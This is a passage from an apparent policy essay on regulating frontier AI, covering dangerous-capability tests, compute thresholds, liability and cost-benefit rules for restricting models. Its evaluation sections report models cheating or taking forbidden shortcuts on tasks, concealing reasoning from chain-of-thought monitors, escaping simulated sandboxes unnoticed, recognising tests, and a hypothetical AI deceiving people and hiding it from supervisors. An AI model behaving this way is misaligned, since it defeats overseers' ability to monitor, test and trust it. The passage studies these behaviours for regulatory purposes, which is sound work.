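On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

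Testers begin by choosing a task to represent the danger. AISI gave the models access to the network of a fictional company, Zero Energy, but no login credentials, and told them to take administrative control of the systems in its research section. The network had encrypted traffic and automatic protection against intruders. But no security staff were watching, one standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. These flaws make the models look more dangerous than they would be against a well-defended company. But Zero Energy lacked the old, neglected systems that many real companies have, which could make it harder to attack than those companies.

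The testers then try to draw out the ability, which researchers call elicitation. They give the model tools, instructions, time and a budget, and if they do this badly, they underestimate what it can do. AISI said better supporting software, more money or a human guide could improve its results, which it called "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. AISI had disabled the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to hack. Disabling them is a sensible way to measure what a model can do, but the results overstate what an ordinary customer could get from it.

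A test score may be imprecise. The research group METR estimates the length of task, measured by the time a human would need, at which a model fails half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. If a law set its capability threshold at 24 hours, the developer could cite the estimate to argue that the model fell below the threshold, and the authority could cite the interval to argue that the model might exceed it.

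The interval is wide partly because METR was running out of hard tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks would take a human 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. New tests can also become too easy quickly. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and OpenAI's models solved it the first time AISI used it.

Cheating distorts scores too. AISI gave five models hacking tasks with clear rules, running each model 475 times. The models took shortcuts or did something forbidden in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Testers who count these runs as successes overstate the skill they meant to measure, but they may overlook a different skill if they count them as failures, since much of hacking is finding unplanned ways in.

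A low score can be misleading even if nobody cheats. If a model fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26 percent, because a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about 5 percent of the time. Attackers can also keep trying. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. If a weaker model succeeded only 10 percent of the time at the same price per run, 20 independent attempts would cost $3,360 and give it an 88 percent chance of getting in at least once, unless the defenders noticed the failures and reacted.

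The last step is to infer real danger from the score. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the Zero Energy result a significant step up, but said it did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team. An authority would need separate evidence about how well likely targets defend themselves and who could get access to the model. The test measures neither, so errors at this step are probably the largest, and they can overstate or understate the danger.

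High scores are generally better evidence that a model has an ability than low scores are that it lacks one. A model that broke into Zero Energy without cheating was able to do so, at least under those conditions. If a model failed, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have drawn it out.

### Models that recognize tests or reveal less of their reasoning

Testers also assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. They can partly check this by reading its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before it answers or acts. Many developers also use a second AI system to monitor this text and the model's actions and try to stop harmful ones.

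AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition-level student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about six minutes for earlier models, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the report. A model that can do this much reasoning without writing it down could, in principle, also plan something harmful without leaving a written trace.

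AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. An OpenAI study from earlier in 2026 was more reassuring. It tested 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks of this general type, and they followed the instructions about their reasoning between 0.1 and 15.4 percent of the time, according to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. Both studies measured whether models can control their written reasoning when told to, so neither shows how often they hide their reasoning unasked.

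In a third experiment, models tried to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. In the weakest sandbox, it escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

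The evidence that models recognize tests is harder to interpret. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs. A model can consider this possibility without believing it or behaving differently because of it. Forkast reported that Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in a test in 16 percent of samples, down from 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. The percentages alone are not enough to tell whether the newer model recognized fewer tests or recognized just as many and wrote about it less.

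Bengio and colleagues reported that in 2025 it became more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI researchers had four models from 2025 play a research assistant inside an AI company, to study whether they would sabotage safety research and whether they could tell these scenarios from real deployment. When AISI later tested two newer Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, neither attempted sabotage on its own initiative, but AISI could not rule out that awareness of the test had changed their behavior.

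These findings weaken some kinds of evidence more than others. A model cannot fake an ability it lacks, so a regulator can still rely on a high score on a hacking test. Good behavior is much easier to fake, so a clean result on a test for sabotage is weak evidence if the model may have detected the test. A test could also make a model look more dangerous than it is, if the model attacks a target only because it judged the target to be simulated.

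This problem will probably get worse as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that improvements in a model's initial training help it reason without writing anything down, and that some later training can increase its control over what it writes. Regulators could respond by letting evaluators examine more than a model's answers. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that tests for deception increasingly require access to the model's internal workings.

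AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehavior is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. But a court that orders a developer to monitor its agents, as Bonta wants in his case against OpenAI, should not assume a monitor that works on this year's models will work on next year's.

### Acting when tests cannot rule out danger

Developers have had to decide what to do when their tests are inconclusive. On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, which its policy called AI Safety Level 3. The policy required these protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this. But the model knew more about such weapons than its predecessors, and the company said it could no longer clearly rule out the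 risk, which it had done for every earlier model. It added filters against requests for help with these weapons and stronger security against theft of the model. On the same day it released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, without the extra protections because it could rule out the risk for that model.

An inconclusive test is a reason to act under this "cannot rule out" standard, but not under a rule that requires proof of danger. The table uses invented numbers to show the errors that result from each rule across 100 models, 10 of which are dangerous.

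| | Test indicates danger | Test is inconclusive | Test indicates safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dangerous models | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 90 harmless models | 1 | 29 | 60 |

An authority that requires proof of danger would act against five models, one of them harmless, and would miss six of the ten dangerous models. An authority that acts whenever it cannot rule out danger would miss only one dangerous model but would act against 30 harmless ones. The second authority would make more mistakes in total, but one kind of mistake may do far more harm than the other.

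The rules also affect how thoroughly developers test. A developer has a reason to pay for better tests that might clear its model if doubt leads to restrictions, but it benefits from testing less thoroughly if an authority needs proof before imposing them. This is a strong argument for the "cannot rule out" standard, provided that a careful developer can remove the doubt.

Developers have found that increasingly difficult. OpenAI applied the same standard to GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and Anthropic revised its policy that month partly because of doubt about biological risk. If test results are inconclusive for nearly every strong new model, the standard no longer separates the more dangerous models from the rest and becomes a general rule that strong models need extra safeguards.

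Acting because a danger cannot be ruled out may be acceptable for filters, which mainly inconvenience some users, but it would be much harder to defend for a suspension. Nobody can rule out that a model has a jailbreak, as Anthropic argued when the Commerce Department restricted Fable, so a law that banned release whenever danger could not be ruled out could keep every capable model off the market.

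OpenAI was less cautious about its higher threshold, Critical. In June it classified GPT-5.6 Sol as below Critical despite doubts about its tests, which is closer to requiring proof that a model has reached the threshold.

The March 2024 text of SB 1047 would have written a version of the "cannot rule out" standard into California law. In a later draft, legislators replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex. Both versions would have required the developer to resolve the doubt, though the new wording sounds easier to satisfy.

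### Computing power as a stand-in for danger

Computing power probably appeals to legislators as a trigger because it avoids these problems with testing. A developer can count the arithmetic operations in a training run before the model exists, and the count does not depend on the testers' skill or on whether the model detects that it is being tested. California's SB 53 and the laws in New York and Illinois set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth as many. Officials can also designate models below that threshold.

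On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of these models set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, credited better algorithms, which let a developer train an equally capable model with less computation.

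Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that SB 53 counts later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) and other material modifications. A developer therefore cannot get under the law's threshold by moving work from the first stage of training to later ones. But Anthropic's figures reportedly include later training as well. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says that the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed this. Most of the company's 2026 models thus appear to fall below the threshold even on California's count.

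Anthropic probably remains subject to SB 53, since one model above the threshold is enough and the company said only that "most" of its models were below it. A commenter replying to backslashN's post guesses that Mythos and Fable were above it.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents in terms of models above its training-compute threshold, and it requires transparency reports only for those models. Anthropic could legally release a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations without such a report, even if it were the most capable model in the world. A developer that had never crossed the threshold would have no duties under the law.

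The count of training operations is also uncertain when a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers. SB 53 does not clearly include the operations used to train the large model, though much of the small model's ability comes from that model.

McCandlish acknowledged that a training compute cut-off of 10^26 FLOPs would by itself miss some capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. The Chinese technology site also paraphrases him as saying that the Hugging Face attack fell outside regulation because of reliance on this cut-off. California officials instead said the attack was not serious enough for the law to require a report.

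Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. A lower threshold would help for a while. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, a tenfold reduction would offset about two years of progress.

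In October, David Sacks, the former White House AI official, objected that a bill Anthropic had drafted with a 10^25 threshold would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). This is a fair objection to a low threshold used alone, but Anthropic's June proposal also set a minimum company size of $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research and development spending, according to Quartz.

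OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested another measure, pretraining loss, as a basis for limits that developers could adopt together. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and lower is better. Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool but doesn't account for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored only 137 on Anthropic's index of overall ability, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss alone would therefore have applied to the weaker model first. Kaplan also warned that developers might respond to such a limit by relying more on reinforcement learning, which can create its own safety problems.

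Computing power remains useful for deciding which companies should test and report, but it is a poor basis for deciding that a model below the threshold is safe. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature. One criterion is whether outsiders can verify that the law covers a model, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The current definition does badly on this criterion because developers usually keep their computing figures secret, and outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's.

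### Misbehavior, company size and the quality of controls

A regulator could instead act on how often a model misbehaves. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published data on how often AI agents cheated on tasks in 25 scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Even a low rate may matter, because agents get many chances to cheat in a day's work. Gray Swan's report says the rate to aim for is "very close to 0%", as quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

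Misbehavior in tests is direct evidence of a fault that measures of computing power or hacking ability don't reveal. But a weak model that cheats constantly may do less damage than a strong one that cheats once a month, and models that recognize tests could misbehave less in them than they would in actual use. A high rate of misbehavior is therefore a good trigger for an investigation or closer monitoring, but a low rate should not exempt a very capable model from other rules.

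Company size is the easiest trigger to check, because revenue appears in audited accounts. A size test also does not become obsolete when algorithms improve. Under SB 53, size only narrows which companies the law covers, because a company must also meet the computing test. If the legislature made either test sufficient, a large developer could not escape the law by training more efficiently. The law would then also cover large companies whose models pose little danger, so the duties that follow from size alone should be light, such as reporting test results. A size test would still miss a small laboratory with a very capable model.

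The quality of a developer's controls may be the best guide to whether its own agents will cause harm, though it is the hardest to measure. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports figures Anthropic published on more than 30,000 agents working at the same time inside the company. Anthropic's monitors blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A separate review after the fact flagged one or two cases per 1,000. The company estimated that it devoted 6 percent of its research computing to safety in one week in July.

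A low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitors miss most violations. To find out which, an inspector could plant known violations in a test and count how many the monitors catch, much as AISI did with its simulated sandboxes. A regulator could then require better controls from a developer whose monitors caught too few, without having to prove how dangerous its models are. Spending on safety is a weaker measure because a company can spend heavily on controls that do not work.

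Such inspections require access that outsiders rarely have. Kaplan proposes letting independent evaluators see laboratories' internal processes. The proposal would also combine tests of a finished model's abilities and of how well it evades monitors with figures on how much AI contributes to developing its successors. A developer could do badly on one measure and well on the others, so a law based on them would have to specify which result triggers which response.

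## Weighing the cost of acting too early against acting too late

Because tests leave much doubt about what a model can do, officials who act on them will sometimes restrict a harmless model and sometimes leave a dangerous one alone. A government could avoid the first mistake by never acting before harm occurs and making developers pay for the damage afterwards. Anthropic proposed something close to this during the debate over SB 1047. Governments would have little reason to act early if the threat of having to pay made developers careful enough.

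### Making developers pay afterwards

The law and economics survey *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) describes a company that spends x on care. The more it spends, the lower the probability p(x) of an accident that causes harm h. Society does best if the company minimizes x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A company that must pay for all the harm it causes faces that same sum, so it chooses the right amount of care without an official telling it what to do.

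Real companies do not always face that sum. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations that decide whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Liability has the advantage when companies know more than officials about the risks, and Anthropic argued in 2024 that developers know their own models best. But officials may know more about hostile hackers and weak points in the power grid, and neither companies nor officials can yet measure models' dangerous abilities well. On this point, liability probably still has the advantage, though less clearly than it would for an ordinary factory.

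Shavell cites estimates that lawsuits take a dollar or more in legal and other costs for every dollar a victim receives. Those costs arise only after an accident, while a regulator costs money every year. Because there are so few frontier developers to supervise, either expense is small compared with the harms in dispute.

A company that expects to escape some lawsuits will take too little care. The textbook remedy is to raise damages. If courts would hold a developer liable for only one in four of the harms it causes, they should award four times the harm, so that the developer pays for the full harm on average. This could matter a great deal for AI, since a hospital may never learn which model its attackers used.

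Some harms give nobody a legal claim. In *The limits of liability*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) mentions election interference and a developer whose disclosures help rivals catch up, which pushes the leading companies to be less careful. He thinks liability should be the center of AI policy, but adds that victims may struggle to collect from a foreign developer with few assets in their country.

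### Damage that exceeds a company's assets

For catastrophic risk, the most serious problem with liability is that a developer may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets and a 0.2 percent chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. A safeguard that costs $200 million a year would halve that chance, preventing $1 billion a year in expected harm. But the developer cannot lose more than its $50 billion, so the safeguard saves it only $50 million a year in expected damages. If liability is its only reason to be careful, it will not buy the safeguard.

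Once the damages from a catastrophe would bankrupt an AI developer, the company has no financial reason to care about causing more harm, even ten times as much. Weil makes this point in Noema with the example of a system that kills a million people. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes of this kind, which nobody could compensate.

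It is less clear how far this problem affects today's developers. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked whether a sudden $20 billion liability would be more than they could pay. He found this extremely unlikely for Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. He thought it could plausibly bankrupt many startups, with Anthropic a possible exception because it might raise the money from investors, and he was unsure about OpenAI. His figures date from mid-2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both grown quickly since then.

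Trout's finding is reassuring about large accidents but not about the worst ones. He chose $20 billion because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. A $1 trillion catastrophe would be fifty times larger, exceed the net assets of each of the four big companies, and use up nearly all of the $1.1 trillion surplus that American property and casualty insurers hold.

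Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, thinks other pressures distort developers' choices more. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. A startup that falls behind its rivals may fail long before anyone sues it over a rare catastrophe. If he is right, liability could deter developers too little even when they can pay damages.

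He proposes making major developers insure against catastrophes, ideally through one specialized insurer that would check their precautions. Weil also supports compulsory insurance, under which a developer could not release its model if it could neither buy a policy nor raise enough capital to cover itself. This would be close to licensing, except that an insurer rather than an official would decide whether a developer could release its model.

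### Punitive damages for near misses

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) addresses the problem of unpayable damages mainly by charging developers for catastrophes that nearly happened. In its example, an AI system runs a clinical trial, tricks or pressures people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that using such a system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which is divided among the participants as punitive damages, so each would receive $20 million on top of the $100,000.

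American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which Weil admits would be hard to prove in most AI cases. The punitive award in his example is also 200 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit multiple would be constitutional. A legislature could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but it could not override a constitutional limit.

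The proposal also works only if near misses happen. If only one in ten such systems failed in a small, visible way, a developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk, unless juries multiplied their awards by ten. In an online discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that companies might learn to eliminate the small failures without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He would therefore base the award partly on how closely the two are linked.

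Weil's proposal might suit the Hugging Face attack, since the damage was limited and officials fear a much larger attack. But a jury would have to estimate how likely that larger attack was, and the same problem makes predicted danger hard to prove in advance. Weil replies that regulators need such an estimate too, and need it sooner, while a jury can learn from how the system failed.

Governments can also use liability and regulation together, which Shavell found is often better than relying on one (*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, 1983). In his model, neither alone reduces risk to the right level, because regulators know too little about the risk and companies take too little care if they may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay.

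### A rule for acting early

Officials can decide whether to act early by comparing the expected harm they would prevent with the cost of preventing it. Acting is worthwhile if

p × H × e > C

where p is the chance of the harm if nobody acts, H is the size of the harm, e is the share of the risk that the action removes, and C is the cost of the action, including the benefits people lose.

Suppose a restriction on a model would cost $20 million and remove half the risk of a harm. The break-even probability, above which the restriction is worth its cost, is that cost divided by the product of the harm's size in dollars and the fraction of the risk removed. This is 4 percent for a $1 billion harm and 0.004 percent, or one in 25,000, for a $1 trillion harm.

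Estimates of p can differ enough to change the decision. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and trained forecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) reports that the middle half of the AI experts' answers ran from 0.25 to 12 percent, with a median of 3 percent. The trained forecasters' median was 0.38 percent. These figures concern extinction over many decades, not what one model might do. The table uses the experts' three figures only to show how much such a spread matters, and adds two much lower values.

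| Chance of the harm (p) | Expected saving if the harm is $1 billion | Expected saving if the harm is $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | $5,000 | $5 million |
| 0.01% | $50,000 | $50 million |
| 0.25% | $1.25 million | $1.25 billion |
| 3% | $15 million | $15 billion |
| 12% | $60 million | $60 billion |

The restriction is worthwhile wherever the saving exceeds $20 million. For the $1 billion harm, the decision changes at a probability between 3 and 12 percent, so officials would restrict the model if they accepted the high estimate but not if they accepted the median. For the $1 trillion harm, restriction is worthwhile under all three experts' estimates, and the decision changes only at a probability between 0.001 and 0.01 percent.

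The cost of the action matters as much as the probability of harm. Withdrawing a model that hundreds of millions of people use could easily cost more than $20 million. If withdrawal cost $1 billion and halved the risk, it would not be worthwhile even if a $1 billion harm were otherwise certain. Against a $1 trillion harm, the break-even probability would rise to 0.2 percent.

The value of e depends on what attackers would do without the model. If they can get the same help elsewhere, e is close to zero. In the Fable dispute, Anthropic in effect argued that e was very small by showing that several weaker models could reproduce the attack code. Withdrawing the model could even increase the risk if defenders relied on it to find and fix flaws, as the security experts who opposed the June order feared.

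The rule treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 trillion as equal to a certain loss of $1 billion. Many people would reasonably pay extra to avoid the gamble, because a society can absorb the smaller loss much more easily. Officials must also put a dollar value on deaths, as American agencies routinely do when writing safety regulations.

### Irreversible harm and the value of learning

Officials can also wait for better evidence before they decide. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma." Officials who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a group of experts he had convened wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The report quotes an earlier description of the dilemma, according to which waiting could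 "even make mitigation impossible" if AI abilities improved in a sudden leap.

Waiting produces evidence. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio says some concerns "were only theoretical until this year", and the article lists early signs of deception and cheating among the abilities models had since shown. Officials who waited that year could base rules on observed behavior.

Evidence may also arrive too late to use. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives the example of a flawed automated trading tool used by many firms, which regulators may have to act against before the damage fully appears. The paper argues that the case for strong intervention can weaken with time, because once officials understand the problem, they may no longer be able to stop it. Some harms are also too large to let happen and then learn from. Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety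 Architecture* (2026) describes a report that puts biological threats and loss of human control in this group.

Another example with invented numbers shows what learning is worth. A developer plans to publish a model's weights, which nobody can then recall. People would gain $50 million a week from the model, or $2.6 billion over the year before better ones replace it. Officials think there is a 10 percent chance that the model is dangerous. If it is, it has a 20 percent chance of causing $100 billion in harm, and keeping the weights private would halve that risk.

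A ban on publication would prevent $1 billion in expected harm at a cost of $2.6 billion, so it is not worthwhile. But suppose officials could find out within two weeks whether the model is dangerous. Delaying publication that long would cost $100 million. The developer would then publish the model unless it proved dangerous, in which case officials would ban publication, preventing $10 billion in expected harm at a further cost of $2.5 billion. The model has a 10 percent chance of proving dangerous, so the expected gain from finding out is $750 million, several times the cost of the delay.

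On these numbers, the delay is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 1.3 percent, while an immediate ban requires a 26 percent chance. Errors in real tests raise the threshold for the delay. If the test missed half of all dangerous models but raised no false alarms, that threshold would be about 2.7 percent, still far below the threshold for the ban.

A suspension does not need less proof merely because it is short. Halving its length halves both the burden it imposes and the time during which it prevents harm. Officials need less proof if they will learn something important during the suspension, or if the danger is concentrated in that period.

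When a model stays on its developer's servers, the developer can withdraw it within hours, so officials can often test it while people continue to use it. To take it offline during the tests, they need some reason to fear harm in that period. An official gave such a reason for the 18-day suspension of Anthropic's models in June, telling Axios that the government first had to strengthen its own systems.

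Suspensions are also only partly reversible. Customers who move to a rival may not come back, and a small developer could run out of money. A suspension without an end date can become a ban in practice, even though officials never had the stronger evidence a ban requires.

### The dispute over probabilities

All these calculations need an estimate of p. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has an estimate for human extinction good enough to justify policy. Forecasters can't count similar past events, as car insurers do, because nothing in the past resembles extinction caused by AI. They also can't calculate the probability from a theory, as scientists partly do for asteroid impacts, because there is no comparable theory of how AI will progress or how governments will control it.

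That leaves personal judgment, and judgments differed widely in the 2022 tournament. The 75th-percentile estimate among the AI experts was at least a hundred times the 25th-percentile estimate among the trained forecasters. The participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

A forecaster's record on other questions cannot show whether they are right about very rare events, because someone who wildly overestimates rare disasters could still have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who knows them just as well but never gives a figure below 1 percent. To be fairly sure of telling them apart, a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring method and about a trillion under another.

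They also raise the political objection that governments should be able to justify restrictions to the people affected, and that a guess is a poor justification for telling companies not to release open models. They accept that forecasts have uses, such as predicting when AI will reach particular milestones.

Hickman (2024) replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, but in vaguer words. Narayanan and Kapoor do this when they predict that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader of their essay similarly argued that if the risk is so uncertain, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restrictions are unnecessary.

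Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, cites its record on Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Its users put the chance of an invasion at 34 percent in mid-December 2021 and 70 percent by 11 February 2022, two weeks before it began, while news articles contradicted one another. This is good evidence that forecasters can make sense of confusing news about a war, but weaker evidence that they can predict whether AI will cause human extinction, because wars have many precedents and this forecast could be checked within months.

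Her better argument is that numbers make people's reasoning easier to check, and one of her examples shows this, apparently by accident. She imagines a skeptic who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million. The skeptic gives a 1 percent chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise the catastrophe estimate to one in a thousand if that attack happened. These estimates contradict each other, which nobody could have detected if the skeptic had only said "very unlikely". A 1 percent chance of facing a one-in-a-thousand risk is already a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the skeptic's total.

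Narayanan and Kapoor are persuasive about extinction, but most pre-harm action against a developer does not depend on estimating the probability of extinction. For a danger such as an attack on hospitals, officials can draw on tests and past incidents, and even an imprecise estimate may be enough to decide. If acting early is justified whenever the probability of harm exceeds 4 percent, and every reasonable estimate lies between 6 and 20 percent, officials can act without resolving the disagreement. If the estimates run from 1 to 20 percent, the calculation does not determine whether they should act.

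When the possible harm is very large, the break-even probability becomes too small for anyone to check. Nobody can reliably distinguish a risk of one in 25,000 from one in 2.5 million. The rule could then support acting on almost any frightening story if the imagined damage is large enough. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. The EU court's refusal to accept "purely hypothetical" risks in the virginiamycin case is a useful safeguard. Officials should have evidence for each main step towards the harm before they multiply its probability by a loss of $1 trillion.

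Another response is to choose measures whose value does not depend heavily on the forecast. Mengesha recommends testing policies against hundreds of plausible futures and keeping those that work in many. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly favor policies that help even if the risk is negligible. The reader who replied to them added, sensibly, that the policies should also help if the risk is high. Incident reporting and access for outside researchers are good candidates because they impose little burden and improve later estimates.

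Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that producing such evidence should be the first aim of regulation. They warn that demands for stronger evidence can delay regulation, as happened with tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985. That history shows why a government should not let companies that control most of the evidence insist on more while withholding what they have, though it does not show that skeptics about AI are wrong.

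### The victims of precaution

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear* that the precautionary principle, taken literally, forbids every option, including doing nothing, because precautions create risks of their own. If an agency keeps a drug off the market until it is sure about the side effects, patients who need the drug may die in the meantime. The public notices deaths caused by a bad drug much more readily than deaths caused by a delay in approving a good one.

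Restricting AI can have similar victims. A hospital may be attacked because its security staff lost access to the model that would have found the flaw, and people nobody can identify may die because medical research was delayed. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe the downsides of drastic restrictions and prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand attacks and accidents. But they acknowledge that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in it. Until a hospital has strengthened its defenses, a policy that relies on them won't protect it.

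Sunstein objected to broad precaution but accepted a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as officials also consider the downsides of the precautions. His objection is decisive against the slogan "better safe than sorry", but much weaker against the rule p × H × e > C, because C includes the harm a restriction does to people.

Officials should apply the same standard of evidence to both sides of that rule. If they dismiss an attack on the power grid as speculative, they should not treat a cure the model might one day discover as certain. This can easily go wrong, as in the *Winter* ruling on naval sonar, where the Supreme Court was more receptive to the Navy's forecasts than to the environmental groups'.

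Mengesha notes that false alarms also erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while missed dangers let harm build up unnoticed. An agency that withdraws a popular model over a trivial flaw may find it harder to act when the next warning is serious.

### Enforcing a promise under the same rule

An authority that acts on a breach can establish fault without estimating p, but it can still use the rule to judge whether enforcement makes anyone safer. That depends mainly on e, the share of the risk that keeping the promise would remove.

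Suppose a lawsuit costs $5 million and officials fear an attack that would cause $1 billion in damage. If the developer had promised live monitoring that would halve the risk, and the lawsuit makes it start monitoring, the lawsuit breaks even when the chance of an attack without monitoring is 1 percent. If the developer had only failed to review a document on time, and the review would have reduced the risk by a thousandth, the lawsuit would not be worthwhile as protection against this attack, however likely the attack was. The state might still sue to discourage other broken promises, including more important ones.

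If a developer left the safeguard with the highest e out of its plan, an authority that can act only when the developer breaks a commitment cannot require that safeguard, however high p and H are.

A breach can also change the estimate of danger. In the earlier example of 1,000 developers, discovering a visible breach raised the chance of inadequate safeguards from 10 to 25 percent. Suppose it also raised the chance that the model with publishable weights was dangerous from 10 to 25 percent. The two-week delay, already worthwhile at 10 percent, would become much easier to justify, but 25 percent would still fall just short of the 26 percent needed for an immediate ban.

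## Who may stop a model, and on what proof: European law and the American bills

Officials need legal authority to stop a model they judge too risky. EU law gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, this power over general-purpose AI models, and the Commission has been able to use it since August 2026. The United States has no law made for this purpose, so the Commerce Department relied on export controls in June. Several bills in Congress would create such a power, but none had passed as of early December.

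### The European Union's AI Act

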